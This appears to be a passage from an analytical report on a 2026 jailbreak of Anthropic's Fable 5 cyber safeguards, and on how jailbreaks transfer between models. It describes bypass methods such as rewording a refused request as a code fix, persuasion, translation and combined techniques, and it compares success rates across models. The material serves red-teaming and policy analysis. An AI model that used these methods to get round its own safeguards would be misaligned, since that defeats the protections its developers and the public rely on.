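Anthropic ran the test itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. It did not publish the code, the prompts, the number of attempts, the success rates or how it decided that two results were the same, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Saying that two models "could" find a flaw leaves out how many attempts each needed. If Fable found it on its first attempt and Haiku needed fifty, an attacker searching through thousands of files would much rather have Fable. It also matters how much help the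 models got. A model that is pointed to the right twenty lines of code has a much easier task than one that is given a whole project and asked what is wrong.

Still, an outright false list would have been risky, because Amazon and the government both had the report and had taken part in the review. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the same view of the capabilities in the report. It is reasonable to accept that widely available models could do what Fable did in Amazon's test.

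The replication compares the models only on the tasks that Amazon chose, so it leaves open the more difficult question of how much more a stronger model would reveal on harder tasks. Fable and Haiku would both spot the flaw in the bookshop's order form. But a Mythos-class model might also repair a subtle flaw that every weaker model misses, and the repair would reveal that flaw in the same way. An attacker who asks for code to be fixed therefore gets more help from a more skilled model.

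There are reasons to think the danger would stay limited. Kahn explains that Mythos stood out for its ability to find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack on its own, and that the technique did not unlock this ability. An attacker would still have to turn each repair into an exploit, and Fable's classifiers might have blocked more advanced requests even in this form. But these arguments only suggest what would probably happen. A direct test would use the technique on real software containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can't, to see whether Fable reveals them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it published no test of this kind.

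### The new classifier

Anthropic responded by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, which Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop reported the block rate as 99.9%. Out of 10,000 attempts, a classifier with that rate would miss about 10, compared with about 100 at 99%.

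The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't explain how many attempts it made or how far the wording could vary before it counted as a different technique. A classifier can catch nearly all the examples its developers trained it on but far fewer new phrasings with the same purpose. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it gives little indication of how hard it would be to find another.

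The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. At launch, all of Fable's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and users were already complaining. Even a small increase would affect heavy users. If the new classifier wrongly blocked one extra coding request in 200, a developer who made 100 requests a day would have an extra request blocked every other day on average.

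When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration. A user who tries the technique on Fable may therefore now get roughly the same result from the weaker model, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. The new classifier did very little to reduce risk from the tasks in Amazon's report, because those tasks posed very little risk to begin with. It is justified only if the technique could also have made Fable reveal the subtle flaws that Opus misses.

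### The government's reasons

The jailbreak was only one of several concerns US officials had. Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the company had heard about the jailbreak only verbally.

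The directive also covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable can't explain that, because approved users of Mythos 5 have no cyber safeguards to bypass. An older dispute may explain it better. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would get access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

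Officials had a more serious argument about the jailbreak than much of the commentary allowed. CyberScoop reports that the administration feared users would jailbreak Fable and reach abilities that Anthropic had described as dangerous, and that Amazon's report convinced officials this would happen soon. On this view, it hardly matters that the vulnerabilities in the report were minor. Officials were alarmed that simple rewording had worked, within days of release, against what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards. Anthropic had also disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

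This also explains why Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 did not persuade officials. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If GPT-5.5 lacks Mythos-level abilities, no jailbreak can elicit them. Fable does have them, so officials could accept every result in Anthropic's replication and still worry more about Fable.

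This argument is weakest where it generalizes from one kind of request to another. Fable's classifiers block a wide range of requests, and those near the harmless end should be the easiest to get through. Getting one of these through is some evidence that the safeguards have gaps, but only testing a request to build a chain of exploits would show whether that would also succeed.

The government says it did its own testing but has given few details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. *How the world's top AI models were revived*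 (Axios, 2026) gives a slightly different account from a US official, who said the government ran its tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the Friday phone call to Anthropic, which left little time to test the jailbreak first. Kessler may have meant earlier work on Mythos.

The same official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap. But CAISI's opinion has reached the public only through an unnamed official and the company it was assessing, and both had reasons to report the part that suited them.

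On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the decision (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. In a letter of 3 August, five senators still described the original security concern as undisclosed, and asked how officials would in future tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk (U.S. Senate, 2026). The test results may show that officials were right about Fable, but nobody outside the government and Anthropic can check them.

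### Three claims that press reports ran together

People defending Fable 5 made, or seemed to make, three claims: that the same jailbreak works on other models, that other models offer the same capability, and that defenders routinely do this kind of work. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

In the earlier example, a chatbot won't give away the ending of a detective novel, but a customer gets the murderer's name by asking for a school play. A rival shop's chatbot might answer the plain question because nobody trained it to keep the secret. The two chatbots then offer the same capability, but we can't tell from the rival's answer whether the school-play trick would work on a chatbot that does refuse. Whether bookshop staff discuss endings every day is a third, separate question.

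In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that "the level of capability displayed there is widely available from other models", named GPT-5.5 as an example, and added that this capability "is used every day by the defenders who keep systems safe". Both claims are about a level of capability. Anthropic did not write that the jailbreak works on GPT-5.5 or that defenders use it.

Press accounts often blurred the difference between the jailbreak and the work the model did as a result. Herrera and Nolan, paraphrasing a source familiar with Anthropic, wrote that the jailbreak "could easily be achieved using other available models", and Axios gave a similar account of what Anthropic told officials. Anthropic's staff may have put it that way on the phone. Axios later described the problem as a flaw that could make a model's guardrails fail, and reported that the experts' open letter had found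 "the same issue" in other leading models. But as Kahn quotes and describes the letter, its point was that GPT-5.5, Kimi and several Claude models can review code for security flaws in a similar way. A reader of the Axios version could reasonably conclude that everyone's safeguards had failed in the same way, when the signatories were arguing that the work needed no special safeguard.

The evidence for the claim about defenders comes mostly from Moussouris and the other signatories of the open letter, who know how their field operates. They are almost certainly right that fixing flaws and testing the fixes is ordinary defensive work. The confusion in this case is easy to understand, because the words that got past Fable's safeguards are ones a defender might type on any working day. But the claim has limited force as a defence of the safeguards, because attackers also want to find flaws,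 and work that is routine for defenders can be useful to them too.

Anthropic's replication is good evidence for the claim about capability on the small set of tasks in Amazon's report. It would support the claim even if every other model had answered the plain request without a trick, which seems to be roughly what happened. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that other public models could find the vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass".

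That result leaves the claim about the jailbreak itself almost untested. A method can get past a refusal only if the model refuses the plain request, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only by Fable. Giving Mythos and Opus the request to fix the code therefore doesn't show that the method transferred to them. Testing that would mean trying the reworded request on models that refuse the plain one and counting how often each gives real help.

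## Checking whether the same method works on other models

A jailbreak transfers when a method made for one model also gets past the safeguards of another. Anthropic's comparison after the Fable 5 dispute did not test for this.

"The same method" can mean pasting identical text into a second model, putting a new request into the same template, or reusing only the underlying idea. Identical text is the easiest to test and the quickest to stop working, because developers block prompts that circulate widely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt published techniques instead of copying them when they tested leading models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that red-teams AI systems. Anyone who reports that one jailbreak works on five models should say whether they changed the wording from one model to the next.

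### Measuring transfer

A fair test begins with a set of harmful requests that every model in the comparison refuses when asked plainly. The tester applies the jailbreak to each request, sends the modified request to each model several times, and has a grader decide which answers contain real help. The tester then checks whether the jailbreak works on the same requests across models more often than expected by chance.

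In an invented example, a tester has 100 harmful requests that models A and B both refuse. With the jailbreak, 60 get through on A and 50 on B. If the two models' failures were independent, about 30 requests (60% of the 50 that get through on B) would get through on both, but the tester finds 45.

| | Gets through on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through on A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Fails on A | 5 | 35 | 40 |
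| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A request picked at random has a 50% chance of working on B. If it worked on A, the chance rises to 75% (45 of 60), and if it failed on A, the chance falls to about 13% (5 of 40). In the other direction, 90% of the requests that worked on B also worked on A (45 of 50). Both "75% transfer" and "90% transfer" would accurately describe the same data, so the figure means little without its direction.

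An attacker who wants help from B cares mostly about the 50 requests that got through on B. Even if only 30 of them had also got through on A, the method would still have worked on half the set. The extra 15 shared requests matter to someone looking for a cause, because they show that the two models tend to fail on the same requests.

An overlap larger than chance predicts can mislead in small tests. With ten requests, six successes on model A and five on model B, the expected overlap is three, but luck alone would produce four or more about a quarter of the time. Mild requests can also inflate the overlap. If 40 of the 100 requests are only slightly harmful, almost any jailbreak will get them through on almost any model, and the two models will appear to share a weakness even if the overlap comes only from those requests.

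Testers repeat each attempt because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak that works on 20% of tries looks like a failure in four out of five single-try tests. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to every prompt. They used the average score to measure how reliably the jailbreak worked and the highest score to measure whether it ever worked.

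The grader can change the result as much as the attack does. Weak graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is vague or useless, and Angell and colleagues found that this greatly overstates transfer. Timm and colleagues used three automatic checks, for whether an answer was compliant, on topic and specific enough to be harmful. On 600 answers, the combined verdict matched human labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% that Timm and colleagues required to call a jailbreak universal. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

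### Transfer tests since 2023

Much of the concern about transfer goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran an automated search on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, to find strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of those strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open model, where no developer was watching, and then use it on other models.

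A method that works on many models can work less well over time. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests in Swahili, but the paper's newer tests found that translation alone had become less effective. Results on whether a method works across models therefore need a date and exact model versions.

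Three more recent tests allow a direct comparison between developers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 attacks made against an open model, unchanged, on five commercial models, and a grader scored each answer from 0 to 5.

| Model | Answers scoring 4 or 5 | Answers scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
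| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

If a 4 counts as success, the attacks transferred well to the OpenAI and Google models and poorly to the Claude models. If only a 5 counts, GPT-5 gave real help on 7 of the 40 attacks and Opus 4.7 on 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models rank in the same order under both rules, but the size of the gap between developers depends heavily on which scores count as success.

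Timm and colleagues ran a much larger test. They made 1,500 combinations of 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. In July 2026 they finished running these against leading models, using up to 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber harm. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of those five fields.

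For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. No universal combinations of either kind were found for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though perhaps for different kinds of harm. But about 178 would overlap even if the two models' failures were unrelated, so the totals can't show whether Grok and Gemini have the same weak spots. The breakdown by technique is more informative. Some techniques raised the success rate on both models and in every field, while others helped in one case and did little or nothing in another.

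*aiXamine* (2026) compared models on fixed attacks and on an adaptive one, in which an attacking AI revises its prompt after each failure. On a group of well-known fixed attacks, Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored between 94 and 100 out of 100 for resistance. On the adaptive attack, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20 respectively. A test that used only those fixed attacks would have made the models look almost equally safe.

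This seems to conflict with the finding that hundreds of fixed combinations worked on the newer Grok and Gemini models. The most likely reason is that Timm and colleagues combined and rebuilt the techniques, while many developers have had years to train their models against the original versions. The two studies also used different requests and graders.

In a September 2026 test of one jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers, the nine most vulnerable models gave fully harmful answers to 84 to 100% of the requests, while several newer Claude models gave none.

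Attackers can also reuse the system that writes the attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an AI that was trained to attack one model by prompt injection and also succeeded against models it had not encountered in training, including GPT-6 Luna.

### Why jailbreaks transfer

One explanation is that developers train on similar data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using small models whose training they could control. They started from 75 models that another group had trained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues then gave every model the same refusal training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

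Researchers sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared which prompts worked on which models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked equally often on two models, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.984 for two copies from the same training run, 0.811 for two models trained on the same text in separate runs, and 0.779 for two trained on different text. Changing the training text made little difference to which prompts worked, compared with repeating the training from a new starting point. The text had more effect on how often a model failed overall, explaining about half of the variation.

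Even the least related models agreed quite closely, and the shared refusal training may be part of the reason. Another part is that some jailbreaks work well on every model and some requests are easy to jailbreak on every model. When Chang and colleagues estimated and removed both effects for one group of prompts, the gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between unrelated models therefore comes from these two effects.

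The strongest jailbreaks carried over well between models, but the exact ranking did not. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained on different text in a separate run. Among 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best after a new training run in only 27% of pairs. These models had a billion parameters or fewer and no classifiers, so the percentages may not hold for a model like Fable 5. If the pattern holds, though, a developer who retrains a model from scratch can't rely on the old model's jailbreak results, even with the same data.

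There is less evidence that shared refusal training gives models the same weaknesses. In a competition on prompt injection, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found similar weaknesses in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the internal signals of a public Llama 2 model predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on versions that people had customised from it. Both results are consistent with an effect of shared refusal training, but related models have much else in common, including the network they started from.

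In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, both rooted in how developers train models to be safe. The first is competing goals. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For example, the bookshop's chatbot from the first section learned to write school plays on request and to keep the ending secret. If someone requests a play containing the ending, it must fail at one of the two.

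The second cause is that a model's abilities extend beyond its refusal training. A model may learn to read Swahili from billions of words of text but learn to refuse mostly from English examples. It can then interpret a harmful request in Swahili without identifying it as one to refuse. The fall in success for translated requests fits this explanation, because developers can add more languages to refusal training.

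*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combinations of techniques, which may succeed together even if each fails alone, because refusal training didn't cover the combination. The many successful combinations on Grok and Gemini fit this explanation well.

Both causes would apply to any developer that trains models in the usual way, so they could explain transfer between companies that share no data. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own tests, found that attacks based on persuasion transferred well between models, as we would expect if competing goals were a cause. But these causes alone can't explain why the same attack works on 70% of attempts against one developer's model and 15% against another's. To explain that difference, we need to know how much each developer did to address the problem and which classifiers it runs alongside its model.

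Angell and colleagues argue that the flaw lies deeper, in how models represent text internally. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how alike two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two lists overlapped. One model might place a question about a fictional murder close to questions about novels, while another places it close to questions about crime. A jailbreak that disguises a request as fiction would probably affect the two models differently.

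No pair of models with very similar representations showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similar representations can't be the only cause of strong transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could arise because models in the same family have much in common, so Angell and colleagues tried to create the similarity themselves. They trained a "student" model on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding examples of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse. The largest increase in the similarity score was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the two models' lists went from sharing about 44 of 100 neighbours to about 59. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student worked better on the model it had copied, in all three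 pairs they tried.

This is the best evidence on any of the causes because it comes from changing one model and observing the effect. The training may have changed more about the student than its representations, and three pairs of open models is a small sample. But the experiment also directly supports another explanation, that models share weaknesses because developers train them on one another's outputs. Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cyber abilities and its later use of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that this happens with leading models too. The student never saw the other model answer a harmful request, so a developer that monitors only for harmful requests would miss this kind of copying.

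The last explanation is that every developer wants its model to help with routine defensive work, so an attacker who asks for the same help will succeed on many models without exploiting a flaw in any of them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the wording in the Amazon case as generic enough to lead weaker models to the same vulnerabilities. The attackers who posed as security testers used similar stories on both Claude and Gemini, which also fits this explanation.

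The large comparisons can't test this idea because researchers deliberately leave out ambiguous requests. Timm and colleagues had experts help remove or rewrite requests that someone could put in innocent terms, so their results show how models handle requests that almost nobody would defend. Transfer could be much more common for the ambiguous security work at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute, and reducing it would mean refusing more defenders.

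These explanations can all be true together. The strongest evidence is that most models share general weaknesses, but there are also large differences between models, which depend on the particular model and how hard its developer has worked on it. Similar training text has the weakest support, though it sounds like the natural cause.

### Where transfer fails

Attacks that work on weakly protected models often fail on strongly protected ones. The clearest figures come from prompt injection, so they are only a rough guide to jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 44 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Those attacks worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5 0% of the time.

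*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same imbalance. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Jailbreaks transfer more easily from well-protected models to weakly protected ones than the other way around, mostly because an attack that beats a well-protected model has already passed a harder test. We should therefore expect a jailbreak discovered on Fable 5 to work on a model with weaker safeguards, and we learn little about Fable 5 when it does. A jailbreak that was made for a weakly protected model and works unchanged on Fable 5 is much more worrying, because it suggests that attackers can develop attacks on other models before using them on Fable 5.

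Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for the four current Claude and GPT models they tested, although the same attack combinations worked hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini. They tested only fixed attacks in ordinary chat and deliberately left out methods that adapt to a live model, which they expect to work better on the most robust systems.

A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran the same two families of attacks on three Claude models and counted an attack as successful when at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. The success rates were 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the later Fable 5.1. The strongest attack also differed between models. The attack that took the least effort, a simple persuasion attack sent once without any adjustment, worked on 0.42%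 of tries against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, so anyone who assumed that the Fable 5 result also held for its successor would have greatly underestimated this attack.

System-level classifiers can stop a jailbreak from transferring even between models with the same weakness. Angell and colleagues recommend such external checks because they think refusal training can't fully fix a problem in the models' representations. Classifiers also make low transfer harder to explain. *ContextualJailbreak* attributes the resistance of the two Claude models to Anthropic's refusal training, but a test through a company's own service measures refusal training and any classifiers together, so classifiers may explain part of that resistance.

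The developer's classifiers don't protect downloaded copies of open models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an old, public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any changes. Open models can still have strong refusals. In *aiXamine*, two open Qwen3.5 models both scored just over 99 overall for resistance, ahead of every commercial model. But anyone who downloads them could train the refusals away.

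Some of the most quoted comparisons come from companies that sell protection against jailbreaks. The United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release* summarises tests by two such security firms. In their tests, with protective instructions added, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 97% for safety and GPT-5 scored 55%. *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from 0DIN, which sells a scanning tool, reports that 130 jailbreaks from the company's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because the model's suspension cut the testing short.

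These firms may have better collections of attacks than most academics, and the fall from 130 to 11 agrees with the independent tests of Fable 5. But the firms make money when customers worry about jailbreaks. A count of working jailbreaks is also hard to compare with other results unless we know how many the firm tried, how often it tried each one and what it counted as success. 0DIN's account of the background is unreliable too, because it names Pliny the Liberator's public jailbreak as the immediate cause of the Fable 5 restrictions, while officials, Anthropic and the press all trace them to Amazon's private report.

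### Using a transfer result

If someone showed that the Fable 5 jailbreak also works on GPT-5.5, using proper tests on requests that both models refuse, that would be evidence of a shared weakness. Both developers would have something to fix, and Fable 5 would be no safer.

The result would reduce what an attacker gains from Fable, but only on tasks that GPT-5.5 does equally well. US officials were worried about tasks that GPT-5.5 does not do as well as Fable.

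Timm and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an attacker refused by one model looks for another that will help. Their Grok and Gemini results suggest that the search would not take long in July 2026, at least for requests those two models could answer well.

A jailbreak's failure to transfer doesn't show that the other models are secure. It may depend on a quirk of one training run, and a slightly different version might work on them. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that his team had found ways to jailbreak every leading model it tested, although the newer ones took much more effort. That could be true even if very few of the jailbreaks transferred between models.

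In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have one jailbreak for all the leading models and chose not to release it. Withholding it may be the responsible choice, but outsiders have no requests, success rates or grading rules to check. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the claim isn't absurd. Still, a single method that worked on both Sol and Fable 5 would be a much stronger result than any in the tests above. Until someone with access to the method publishes a proper comparison, the claim should carry little weight in judging any particular model.

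Researchers who find a jailbreak that works on more than one company's models may not be free to warn everyone it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, explain that the contracts for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes on biological, chemical and nuclear risks forbid participants from disclosing their findings without permission. It is unclear whether the contracts allow a researcher to report the same jailbreak to a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such contract and explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies.

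## Telling defensive security work from attack

A jailbreak matters much less if it only gets a model to do work that the developer should have allowed anyway. Anthropic made this point when it said that the capability in Amazon's report is one defenders use every day. To judge that claim, we need to know what defenders do and how much of it attackers would also ask a model to do.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

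In the Fable 5 example, a bookshop website pays out when a customer orders minus three books. The developer who maintains the site might start by asking a model to check the order code for security problems. An attacker with a copy of the code would make the same request.

Models and scanning tools raise false alarms, so the developer next asks for a short script that proves the flaw is real by placing the order and showing the refund arriving. An attacker wants that script too. The developer then repairs the flaw and runs the script again to confirm that the repair works. As the Fable 5 case showed, an attacker can learn from the repair and use the script against shops that haven't made the same repair.

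Investigating a break-in causes similar confusion. The investigator pastes the intruder's commands and malicious code into a model and asks what they did. Most of that text comes from an attack, so a classifier that looks for attack material will find plenty of it.

Defensive security work differs from an attack in who owns the system and what the person does with the answer, and neither is clear from the request. The work itself differs only later, when attackers take control of the system, hide their presence and copy out the data. Most defenders don't need to do these things. The main exceptions are penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report how they did it.

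How much a proof of concept helps an attacker depends on the flaw. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on. A proof of concept for it makes PHP crash, which is of little use to a thief, but a published exploit for the same flaw gives the attacker remote control of the server. For the paper, three security experts scored the proofs of concept in 430 tasks from 1 (it shows only that someone can trigger the flaw) to 4 (it does the damage itself, or needs only trivial changes to do so).

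To check that the scores were meaningful, the researchers asked two open models to write working exploits with and without a proof of concept to start from. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without one and 26 with one, while MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. On the 24 tasks at level 3, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 and MiMo from 11 to 18. The tests were small, but a high-scoring proof of concept clearly saves an attacker much of the work.

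However, two experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and in about one comparison in six they disagreed even on whether a proof of concept belonged in the safer half of the scale. If specialists with time to think differ this often, a classifier that decides in a moment will make many decisions that some reasonable expert would call wrong.

### What security workers use every day

The statement that security professionals use something "every day" could refer to the security work itself, jailbreaks as test tools, or rewording a request that a model has wrongly refused, and the evidence for each is very different.

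Surveys strongly suggest that AI-assisted security work is common. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security workers, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61% use AI in red-teaming, up from 33% a year earlier, though only 27% called their use of AI mature. The Journal of Accountancy reports that in the same survey, active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78%. MSSP Alert reports a survey by Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, in which 74% of hackers said AI had proven valuable to them, up from 23% in 2023.

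These figures are self-reported, and security vendors sponsored the SANS survey. They also give little detail about which tasks the AI did, since a tester who uses a model only to tidy up reports might count as a user. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) is more relevant. Wordfence pays researchers who report flaws in WordPress software. Between late November 2025 and the following April, the share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66%. Each report describes a vulnerability, so the rise is good evidence that finding flaws with AI has become routine.

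Jailbreak testing is a real job too, but a narrower one. Companies that offer chatbots to customers pay people to find out how they misbehave, and those people need jailbreaks to do it. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) describes a free tool for this work from the security firm SpecterOps. A tester sends the chatbot an unsafe request, first plainly and then using a set of known jailbreak techniques, and the tool records every attempt. After the company changes its safeguards, the tester can run the same set again to see whether the change helped. Gupta compares the tool with PyRIT, an established framework for the same job. Bounty programmes are further evidence of demand for this work. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

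We can't infer how many people do this work from the existence of tools and programmes. The SANS figure for red-teaming doesn't measure this either, because it refers to using AI to test a company's network rather than to testing the AI itself.

There is even less evidence on how often defenders reword refused requests. Researchers have measured how often models refuse defenders' requests and how much rewording helps, but not how often working defenders try it. Many probably do, since rewording takes seconds. A refusal followed by a reworded request looks the same in the logs whether it comes from a frustrated defender or from someone like the supposed contest player who was attacking a real system, so strict penalties for repeated attempts would affect both.

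Only the security work is clearly an everyday activity, and that is what Anthropic's remark was about.

### Anthropic's four categories

In its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups, each with a long list of examples.

| Category | Two examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; hiding malware from security software | Block |
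| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing vulnerabilities that someone has already identified; analysing logs | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

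The prohibited group contains work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly practise some of these techniques, such as evading detection, but prohibits them because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. An act in the high-risk group can be a crime or a paid service, depending on who does it and with whose permission. Fable 5 can't establish who is acting or whether they have permission, so it blocks the act in either case.

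Classifiers may still interrupt work listed as benign. The list includes taking malware apart to see how it works, but an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page warned that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis, and invited affected professionals to apply for special access. This may not be a contradiction, since Anthropic had said that the classifiers might change over time, and the page covers several models.

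Anthropic's full lists put some vulnerability finding in the high-risk group and some in the low-risk group because this work has its own rule. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to let it find the rest. If Kimi K2.7 can find a flaw, a refusal from Fable hardly slows an attacker and deprives a defender of help. If only Fable can find it, an attacker could exploit the flaw before anyone else knew it existed. Anthropic separately blocks automated exploit writing, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch or a public report.

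The reasoning is sound, but the rule is hard to apply. A request to check a file for security problems looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a handful of people in the world would notice. The system can often tell which it is only after the model has searched the file. If Fable reviews nine files and stops at the tenth, an attacker learns which file to study. Moussouris made a similar point about a biology question that Fable had blocked, noting that a refusal itself leaks information.

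The rule also holds back the flaws that defenders' other tools miss, which are the ones they most need to know about. Anthropic accepts this drawback for anonymous users and tries to reduce it for others through the access programmes described below.

### A borderline request

Suppose the bookshop's developer has repaired the flaw and asks Fable 5 for a script that orders minus three books, to check that the site now rejects the order. Anthropic classifies fixing a known vulnerability as benign and developing an exploit as high-risk. The request fits both descriptions, and the published lists don't establish which classification takes priority.

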